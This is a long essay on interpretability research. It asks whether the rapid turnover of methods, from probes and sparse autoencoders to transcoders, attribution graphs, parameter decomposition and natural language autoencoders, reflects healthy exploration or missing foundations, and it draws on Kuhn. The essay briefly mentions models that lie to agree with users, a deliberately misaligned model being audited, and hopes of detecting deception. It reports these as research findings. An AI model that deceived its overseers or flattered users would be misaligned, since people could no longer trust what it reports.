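# Whether Rapid Method Turnover in Interpretability Signals Healthy Exploration or Missing Foundations

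## What is being replaced, and the two ways to read it

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its inputs, its internal activity or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A large language model has billions of weights, with no record of what any of them is for, so its engineers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, try to identify the internal parts and steps by which a network computes its output.

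Since the early 2010s, interpretability researchers have replaced their leading method every few years, and lately every few months. People read this method turnover in two ways. On the exploration view, it is the searching expected of an early field, and it selects better tools. On the missing-foundations view, it shows that the field lacks validated units and tests that later work could build on. Judging between these views requires some idea of what a method takes in and what it produces.

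### One model and one question

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines whether the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents that a statement is false, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The model splits a sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. An activation is such a list, or a single number computed inside the network. A neuron is a single hidden unit with one activation value per input position. In an image classifier, for example, one neuron may have a high value wherever the picture has a curve and a value near zero elsewhere. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as "this sentence is about a city" or "this statement is false".

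An interpretability method takes in some of these numbers, usually together with a set of example inputs, and gives out a claim about the model. The simplest such method is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read a chosen property from activations. Poulis and colleagues ran 1,594 sentences about cities through the model, half of them true, and recorded the activation at the final full stop. They trained the probe on 70% of the sentences and kept the rest for testing. Its formula is

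p(true) = σ(w · h)

where h is the activation with the average activation subtracted, w is a list of 4,096 learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The list w amounts to a direction in the space of activations: the further an activation lies along it, the more confidently the probe labels the sentence true.

From layer 4 on, these probes sorted new sentences of the same kind almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Between layers 4 and 10, the probes got these almost exactly backwards, ranking false statements above true ones. They had learned a feature that accompanies truth in plain sentences and falsehood in negated ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, but others remained. A probe trained on claims about lists of two cities scored 0.57 on claims about lists of five,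 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. High accuracy on the original sentences did not predict either failure.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it, by copying an internal value from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with LLaMA-2-13B, an older model of the same family. They wrote two prompts that differed in one word, with the last statement saying that either Toronto or Chicago is in Canada, and asked the model to label that statement true or false. They saved the activations from the Toronto run, inserted them one at a time into the Chicago run, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". The activations that mattered were over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and just before the answer. Those at the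 end of the statement interested them most because information about the whole sentence seems to collect there.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Marks and Tegmark averaged the activations of true sentences about cities, subtracted the average for false ones, and added the difference to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The edit scored 0.77, and the reverse edit, from true to false, scored 0.90. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although both directions classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

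In the same experiment, Marks and Tegmark also applied the method to text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether the last word was likely. The resulting direction scored 0.70 and 0.54, but probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. They suspect the reason is that true vocabulary statements are also more probable than false ones. So a direction can steer a model's answers about truth without being a direction for truth, and a researcher who relied on steering alone would have missed the difference.

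### From neurons to features

All these methods divide a network into units of analysis. The neuron is the obvious candidate because it is already part of the network's design, but one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active learns little about what the model is processing.

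One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen in very small networks. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then computes an approximation of x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It is trained to minimise the squared error of this approximation.

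For example, suppose three features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The stored vector is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, and replace a negative result with zero.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Stored pair | Raw readings | After ReLU |
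|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When three features share two dimensions, a feature that occurs alone is recovered intact, two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Elhage and colleagues call this damage interference, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how often features coincide. If each is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of inputs. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would lose that feature in the 5% of inputs where it is active. Sharing dimensions also produces polysemantic units, since each of the two stored numbers changes with more than one feature.

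In experiments by Elhage and colleagues with 20 features and five dimensions, a network trained on features that were nearly always active represented the five most important and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it represented more than five. A network without the ReLU never did. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and work published in 2026 has reopened the question.

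Polysemanticity can have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition.

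If features do lie along overlapping directions, a method has to find those directions without knowing them in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network built for this, rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAE in three equations, whose symbols are simplified here.

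Encoding: f = ReLU(Ex + a)

Reconstruction: x̂ = Df + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

Here x is the activation. The matrix E and the offsets a turn it into a much longer list f, with one entry for each of the m dictionary items. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its entry in f, plus a fixed offset c. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items for a layer of 512 neurons.

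The first term of the loss, the squared error, pushes the reconstruction towards the original activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the total activity in f multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions sum to zero, so the pair (1, 0) has infinitely many exact descriptions, including strengths of 1, 0 and 0, strengths of 2, 1 and 1, and strengths of 6, 5 and 5. The squared error is zero for all of them, but the sparsity penalty is smallest for the first, whose strengths total 1, compared with 4 and 16 for the others. Later versions, including the one He and colleagues trained, penalize the number of active entries instead of their total size.

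Neither term measures whether a person can understand a dictionary entry or whether the model uses it. Researchers check that afterwards, and different checks can give different results. When He and colleagues allowed more active entries, the share of the activations' variation that the SAE captured barely changed, but the language model, running on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations, generally predicted text better. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working, as test error is used elsewhere in machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

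### The case for exploration and the case for foundations

Those who hold the exploration view find that last admission unsurprising. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that a mature science can rely on standard measurements because it knows which hypotheses are in play, and that interpretability does not. Their example is a physicist of the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy. Nuclear physics was not among the candidate explanations, so even rigorous tests of those candidates could not have given the right answer. Such a field must first find its hypotheses, and a metric adopted too early can mislead it. When summary statistics favoured a change to dictionary training, their own team looked at the actual features and found that the statistics had misled them. On this view, researchers should expect to drop methods, because the field learns what to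 measure by trying them.

As their standard, Olah and Jermyn look for patterns too intricate to be noise or a product of the instrument, like the cells Robert Hooke saw under his microscope. They concede that it is easy to fool oneself this way. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that sway a classifier, can look richly structured mostly because the image is. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by an OpenAI researcher, makes a more quantitative case for the same optimism. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field uses weaker tests and moves to stricter ones as it improves. On this account, a healthy field finds flaws in its metrics and replaces them.

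Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the missing-foundations view most sharply. They write about explainability, their broader term for methods that explain a finished model, and argue that the field works in the wrong order, building methods before it has settled what an explanation is for and how to tell a good one from a bad one. They acknowledge that deep learning also found its methods first and its theory later, but argue that its researchers could select methods without theory because everyone could see predictions improve on benchmarks. Explainability lacks such a clear signal, so they think more ad hoc methods will probably add to the confusion. Their criticism applies to methods that promise to be useful to somebody, and they exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. Much of mechanistic interpretability could fall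 under that exemption, though not when its researchers promise safer models.

A second argument on this side is that the methods may not work even on an easy case. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a 2024 post, takes this argument from neuroscience. Engineers understand a microprocessor at every level, but disabling its parts one by one does not reveal how it is organised to someone who doesn't already know, however many results they collect. The post likens this technique to activation patching.

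Neither side claims that the field has firm units or a trusted measure of success. Elhage and colleagues, for example, considered three working definitions of "feature", wrote their paper with the one that ties features to "neurons in sufficiently large models" in mind, and warned against settling on any definition too soon. The two sides disagree about whether researchers can recognise a better method without such units and measures. Their positions can be combined as advice. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic" and also to do the deep theoretical work that would give it solid foundations. But the two positions conflict as readings of the field's history, because they lead to different expectations about what the record contains.

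### Tools, units and goals

"Turnover" covers changes of very different depth, some of which replace only the tool and still produce the same kind of result. Taking the difference between two averages instead of running a logistic regression still yields a direction for truth, and an SAE that counts its active entries still yields a dictionary. Researchers can compare such methods on the same measures. For example, He and colleagues chose their version of the SAE because earlier work had found it slightly better than its competitors at trading sparsity against accuracy. This kind of turnover fits easily with the exploration view.

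Changing the unit of analysis is a deeper change. Researchers have moved from neurons to SAE features, and some have moved to parameter components, which divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. A catalogue of what each neuron responds to can't be converted into one of features, so earlier work may not carry over even when the new unit is better.

Research goals change too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) raised the hope of listing all of a model's features and thereby guaranteeing that the model would not deceive. By the end of 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was defending the goal of full understanding against colleagues who had turned to more modest, immediately useful work. One commenter replied that no human could keep every detail of such a system in mind, and that a goal reduced to robust partial answers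 would hardly differ from the modest work. When the goal changes, researchers can drop a method that hasn't failed at anything new, and its replacement can look better because its task is easier.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

The most direct evidence would come from testing old and new methods on the same task. If turnover selects better tools, newer methods should beat their predecessors on a task designed for neither. If foundations are missing, each method will tend to have its own measure of success. Comparisons that look clean are often confounded. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* contrasts a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour, which needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, with newer explanations of similar behaviours that need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer explanations also met a slightly stricter test.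 But they describe models that researchers trained specially to be simple, and the essay acknowledges that this muddies the comparison.

It also matters whether later work preserves earlier findings. Research on truth directions has done so fairly well. Poulis and colleagues confirmed the 2023 result for simple facts and identified where it stops holding. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes that carried over to most tests of honesty scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on lies that a model tells to agree with its user. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that models learn to encode truth linearly because true statements tend to appear together, so separating them from false ones helps predict the following text. These studies build on one another, but they all use linear probes, so they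 cannot show whether findings survive a change of method.

A null test checks that a method finds nothing where there is nothing to find, for example in an untrained network. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) than from trained ones. One such failure is excusable in a young field, but if turnover is healthy exploration, the next methods should pass the same test. If they fail it too, the field has not been selecting for more reliable methods.

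Repeated runs can help show whether a method's results are identifiable, meaning that the data and the method's assumptions allow only one explanation. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should learn much the same dictionary if the entries are parts of the network. If the dictionaries differ, both might still be useful for steering or monitoring, but there would be little reason to treat either as the list of the model's features.

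The return of rejected ideas is the hardest sign to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers have often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings that language processing researchers already had. Reviving an idea can be sound if someone has shown that the original objection was mistaken or no longer applies. If nobody has, either researchers have forgotten the objection or it had little to do with why they abandoned the idea.

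## The record of replacements, 2013 to 2026

The history of interpretability is observational data, because nobody assigned methods to research groups at random and each group changed its tools for its own reasons. Five facts about each replacement are still relevant to whether turnover signals healthy exploration or missing foundations: when it happened, what the new method did differently, why researchers wanted the change, whether they evaluated both methods on the same test, and what carried over from the old method.

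### Single neurons and feature visualisation

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tried to learn why image classifiers worked so well by making pictures of what the hidden layers of one classifier, AlexNet, responded to. Early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Two years later other researchers found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. To work out a neuron's role, researchers collected the inputs that activated it most strongly. With image models they could also use feature visualisation, which starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the neuron's activation until a recognisable pattern appears.

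A researcher who works on parameter decomposition recalls in the 2025 post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that finding any structure at all counted as success, because part of the deep learning community doubted there was any to find. The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined it to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which were then the usual way to explain image classifiers but were increasingly doubted.

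The neuron period ended slowly because of polysemanticity. Researchers had described polysemantic neurons by 2016, and Olah stressed the difficulty in 2018. In 2023 a team used GPT-4 to write explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure as evidence against using the neuron as a unit. GPT-4's limits as an explainer may account for some of the failure.

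Several groups tried standard statistical methods that look for patterns across many neurons, such as principal component analysis. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), these methods fell out of favour because they cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions. If superposition is real, they must miss most features.

### Sparse autoencoders

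An SAE's dictionary has no such limit. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and argued that these were better units of analysis than neurons. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024 researchers had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters. In a demonstration in May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything.

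Defects accumulated alongside these successes. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers that included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, listed them in January 2025:

- When researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.
- Larger dictionaries split features. An entry for cats gives way to entries for Siamese cats, Persian cats and so on, with no obvious place to stop.
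- Larger dictionaries also absorb features. An entry for words beginning with "e" stays silent on "elephant" because "elephant" has an entry of its own.
- The entries depend on the training text. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one.
- An SAE describes the activations that go into and come out of a computation, and leaves the computation itself unexplained.

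The last two complaints matter most for the missing-foundations view. A network's fundamental units should not depend on which text a researcher feeds it.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons, processes each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to follow features through the MLP. SAEs made this hard because each SAE feature combines many neurons, so researchers could measure the link between an earlier and a later feature only on one input at a time. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, a researcher cannot tell from that sentence whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish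 surnames always do.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

T(x) = D · ReLU(Ex + a) + c

Loss: ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The list f is again ReLU(Ex + a), with one entry per feature. The direct influence of feature i on feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the output and eⱼ is the direction that activates feature j. Only fᵢ changes with the input. The product in brackets is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for every input at once.

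Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference well within chance. On three models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at combining sparsity with accurate text prediction, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. Transcoders therefore offered an ability that SAEs lacked and performed no worse on these tests, as we would expect if method turnover reflects healthy exploration.

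*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024) addressed a different shortcoming. Many features persist across a model's layers, so training a separate SAE for each layer finds the same features repeatedly. In the paper's hypothetical example, three features appear as 13 entries across the layers' SAEs. A crosscoder would ideally list only three, because it computes a single list of features from the activations of several layers and reconstructs all those layers from that list.

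Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder with 18 SAEs on an 18-layer model, and which did better depended on the measure. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It also described the whole model's activity far more concisely. At large computing budgets, however, it needed about twice as much computing power to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary and warned that the causal mechanism a crosscoder describes probably differs from the model's own. They also used crosscoders to compare two models, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features belonging to only one model, which were of most interest, tended to be active on many inputs and polysemantic, the defect that dictionaries were supposed to fix.

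Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, combine the two ideas. A cross-layer transcoder reads activations at one layer and predicts the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Researchers substitute it for the MLPs to make a "replacement model", run a prompt through it, and draw a graph of the steps. The open-source version, *circuit-tracer* on PyPI, calculates the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every other feature and on the output. Error nodes hold whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. To check a graph, researchers set a feature to a new value and see whether the model's output changes as the graph implies.

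Anthropic released its tools in May 2025, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations replicated and extended the work, so uptake was not limited to one laboratory. But each graph covers a single prompt and describes a stand-in for the model, so the warning about crosscoders applies here too.

### Parameter decomposition

Researchers who turned to parameter decomposition thought activations were the wrong thing to divide up. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add that a transcoder computes a different kind of function from the network it imitates, so an engineer cannot tell from its features which weights to edit.

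*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) divides a network's weights into components that must meet three requirements. They must sum to the original weights, so that the researcher can neither invent a mechanism nor leave one out. As few as possible should be necessary for any one input, so a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should be removable when the input has nothing to do with the sky. Each component must also be simple. Otherwise the whole network would qualify as a single component, since it equals the original weights and no input would need more than that one component.

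In that first version every component was as large as the network, which made the method expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), from June, used smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which each piece responds to one direction v in the incoming activations and writes one direction u into the outgoing ones. A second network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is for the current input. Training then turns the unnecessary pieces down by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

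The amounts differ from piece to piece because removing all the seemingly unnecessary pieces together can hide a mistake. If two pieces push the output equally in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing either one alone does damage. Random amounts will usually expose such a pair. But there are too many combinations to try them all, and a random sample can miss the most harmful ones. The April 2026 version, by Bushnaq and colleagues, therefore also searches for the most harmful removals and trains against them.

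They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial model. The method divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 for each token. With only the pieces identified as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The GPT-4 result that counted against SAEs was 10%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the SAE replaced one layer of a huge model and the decomposition covered every layer of a tiny one, but the decomposition still clearly loses performance. It also failed when a determined search was made for pieces whose removal would do harm. Its predictions still partly resembled the original's after 20 search steps, but no longer did after 160.

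Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the pieces found by parameter decomposition with transcoder features on the same model. When each method was trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition predicted text better at every level of sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. The test favoured parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders train on intermediate activations. With matched training objectives, parameter decomposition no longer did better in every comparison, but its results depended less on whether the training objective matched the test.

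*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that requiring components to sum to the weights leaves no room for missing mechanisms. A commenter questioned this, asking what would happen if researchers could explain many components but were left with a big one they could not. The 2026 version has such a leftover component, defined as the original weights minus all the pieces. Without it, and with every piece switched on, the model performs as the original did after 82% of its training. The leftover is therefore fairly small, but the components sum exactly to the weights only when it is included.

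### Putting activations into words

By 2025 some researchers were training language models to describe activations in plain English. One such model, called an activation oracle, receives a prompt in which activations from another model replace some of the tokens, followed by a question about those activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents it as a general-purpose explainer that accepts activations from any layer, as well as the directions in an SAE's dictionary. To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, for example from the text that produced the activations.

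Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to avoid that restriction. They also wanted to avoid the fixed vocabulary of an SAE, which has gaps and whose entries somebody still has to interpret. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a short text. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ. Both train to make the guess accurate, and the researchers score them by

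1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. After a warm-up on summaries written by another model, the pair scored 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so this design uses the quality of the reconstruction as a proxy for the truth of the explanation. Nothing in the training forces the text to be true, and sometimes it is false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Still, automated auditors with access to NLAs found the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour more often than auditors using the baseline methods did.

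A closely related system by the researcher Chalnev shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's texts were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better. By November 2026 researchers were also checking whether NLAs add anything to asking the model directly. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses essays by native speakers of nine languages and also asks the model for each fact in 32 phrasings.

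### The sequence in one table

| New method | What it did differently | Stated reason | Same test as the older method? | What researchers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation and single neurons, 2013–2021 | Studied hidden units | To learn what hidden layers do; later, doubts about saliency maps | No shared measure; finding structure was enough | Pictures as evidence |
| SAEs, 2023 | Replaced neurons with dictionary entries | Polysemantic neurons | Yes; a human rater favoured SAE features | Reading the inputs with the highest activations |
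| Transcoders, 2024 | Predicted an MLP's output from its input | SAE links held for one input at a time | Yes; equal or better | The SAE's form and sparsity penalty |
| Crosscoders, October 2024 | Used one dictionary for many layers | Duplicate features across layers | Yes; the winner depended on the measure | Sparse dictionaries |
| Attribution graphs, March 2025 | Traced one prompt through a replacement model | To show the steps behind a behaviour | Interventions checked the graphs themselves | Transcoders, spread across layers |
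| Parameter decomposition, 2025–2026 | Divided weights | Activation methods leave the computation unexplained | Yes, against transcoders; its clear lead vanished with matched objectives | Sparsity, removal tests, graphs |
| Activation oracles and NLAs, 2025–2026 | Described activations in free text | Fixed vocabularies; entries that need interpreting | In part; better at one audit, but a related system lost to probes | For NLAs, reconstruction as the training goal |

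Almost every change addressed a specific defect in an earlier method, and most new methods reused much of the older ones. This is some evidence for the exploration view, and the methods seem to have changed less than the list of names suggests. Transcoders and crosscoders are close relatives of the SAE, while the moves to weights and to free text were larger changes. Some researchers also went back to single neurons in 2026, so the sequence does not run in one direction.

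But in each comparison described here, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the test. They chose the measure and knew their own method best, so one would expect a run of favourable results even if the new methods were no better.

Findings are harder to trace than tools, but at least one has been supported by a second method. Anthropic's researchers earlier used attribution graphs to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 picks a rhyme before it writes the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, a couplet about a hungry rabbit and found signs of the same planning using an NLA. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's text, along with related words, converted the edit back into an activation, and added it to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is encouraging, though both studies came from the same laboratory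 and the second team knew what to look for.

### How SAEs rose and fell

Christopher Potts gave a much less flattering account of the SAE years in 2026. In his telling, from late May 2024 to late March 2025 people used "mechanistic interpretability" as if it meant SAEs, and junior researchers thought no other approach was conceivable. He had objected in August 2024, writing that there was "no record of empirical successes" to justify setting the alternatives aside. He thinks the Golden Gate demonstration won the field over, even though its makers had not compared it with instructing the model to talk about the bridge. Critical evaluations by outsiders then made little difference, he says, and opinion turned only when influential insiders became critical. The reversal was so fast that Potts calls it irrational as well.

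Potts has a stake in this because he helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did badly and works on causal methods that compete with them. Still, his complaint about evidence was largely fair in August 2024. Researchers had shown that people could interpret SAE features, but they had little evidence that SAEs did useful tasks better than simpler methods.

His account of the exit fits the dates less well. Transcoders and crosscoders appeared in 2024. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and Sharkey and colleagues' list of defects followed in January 2025. All of these came before the end of March, when Google DeepMind researchers published their negative results on SAEs and Anthropic introduced attribution graphs. Researchers, some of them insiders, had therefore published technical reasons for leaving well before the mood changed.

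But those reasons do not explain the timing. Sharkey and colleagues still described SAEs and their relatives as the most popular methods of their kind. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* calls the Google DeepMind results the last straw, which suggests that the defects had built up for some time and that a prominent team's verdict then made it acceptable to act on them. The verdict moved opinion both because it contained new evidence and because of who delivered it. Researchers had another reason to look elsewhere later that year, when some laboratories changed their goals.

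The move away from SAEs was also only partial. Attribution graphs still rest on sparse dictionaries, and He and colleagues were training new SAEs in 2026. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a long chapter on SAEs and their variants.

### Methods that stayed in use

Probes are one of two kinds of method that lasted through these replacements. They became popular around 2016, but within a few years critics showed that many probing studies lacked proper baselines. Researchers responded by adding control tasks, limiting how complex a probe could be, and testing whether the model used the information a probe found. Probes now serve as a standard for judging newer methods, as in the comparison with Chalnev's system.

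Causal interventions have also lasted. Neuron researchers switched units off to test their claims, and by 2020 others were using activation patching on language models. Newer methods still rely on intervention. Researchers check attribution graphs by changing features, parameter decomposition removes pieces during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test their claim about the rhyme. Barez and colleagues treat causal verification as its own topic, alongside the methods that find features.

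The turnover has mostly affected methods for proposing what a network's parts are, while methods for testing those proposals have changed less. This is evidence against the strongest form of the missing-foundations view, that the field has nothing stable to build on. But the evidence is limited, because the tests have weaknesses of their own, as Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment showed.

### What a history can show

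The dates show that critics had described the main defects of SAEs before opinion turned, so researchers did not invent those reasons afterwards to justify a change of taste. The record can also show whether anyone ran a comparison, and whether a tool or finding outlived the method that came before it.

The record is not enough to tell whether methods were replaced on merit or because of fashion. For that, one would need to know how the abandoned methods would have done with the same money, computing power and talent as their replacements. The record has no such cases, because a promising method attracts people, who then make it work better. Published histories also leave out most of the methods that failed early. The seven rows of the table are not independent trials either, since Jack Lindsey worked on crosscoders, attribution graphs and NLAs, and Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey helped both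 to list the faults of SAEs and to build parameter decomposition.

The early history of SAEs shows the difficulty. SPINE, published in 2017, was a sparse autoencoder that made word vectors easier to interpret. Its goal was much the same as that of the 2023 work, but it set off no comparable wave of research. The idea may have needed a famous laboratory behind it, or it may have come too early, before there were large language models to explain and before *Toy Models of Superposition* had given researchers a reason to expect more features than neurons. The dates fit both explanations equally well.

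## Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Other ideas, like SPINE, have gone unnoticed until someone else arrived at them again. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed a Sun-centred astronomy in the third century BC, when the Earth-centred system had no problems that his idea could have solved. Astronomers took up the idea some eighteen centuries later, once they recognised that the older system was failing. On this account, people ignore an idea when their field does not yet have the problem it solves.

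Many interpretability researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense, meaning that it has no shared concepts, methods or standards of success. If they are right, we should expect methods to be adopted and dropped, but if the field does have a paradigm, the repeated changes in its main tool need a different explanation.

### What turnover means at each of Kuhn's stages

Kuhn first defines a paradigm, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, as a research achievement impressive enough to draw scientists away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. His main example of a field without one is the study of electricity in the early 1700s, when there were almost as many theories as leading experimenters. One group treated attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another started from conduction and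 pictured electricity as a fluid. Some of the fluid theorists tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then won over most of the field, although his theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Before Franklin, every writer on electricity had to build the subject from its foundations. Afterwards, researchers could take the foundations for granted and do more detailed work with specialised equipment. Kuhn calls such work normal science, and says scientists seldom change their main tools while doing it because retooling is "an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it".

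An anomaly is a result that a paradigm ought to explain but doesn't. Scientists usually live with anomalies, and they are often right to. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics.

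When every attempt to explain an important anomaly fails, a crisis may follow. The rules of research become less clear, and rival versions of the theory multiply. The phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance, had almost as many versions by the early 1770s as there were chemists studying gases. A paradigm shift follows if scientists agree on a successor, though the new paradigm never solves quite all the problems that the old one did.

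| Stage | What scientists share | What frequent changes of method would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-paradigmatic | No agreed methods, and no agreed facts to explain | Expected, because each school starts from its own foundations |
| Normal science | A paradigm and the puzzles it leaves | Surprising, unless the changes are refinements |
| Anomaly | A paradigm with a stubborn failure | Repairs to the existing method |
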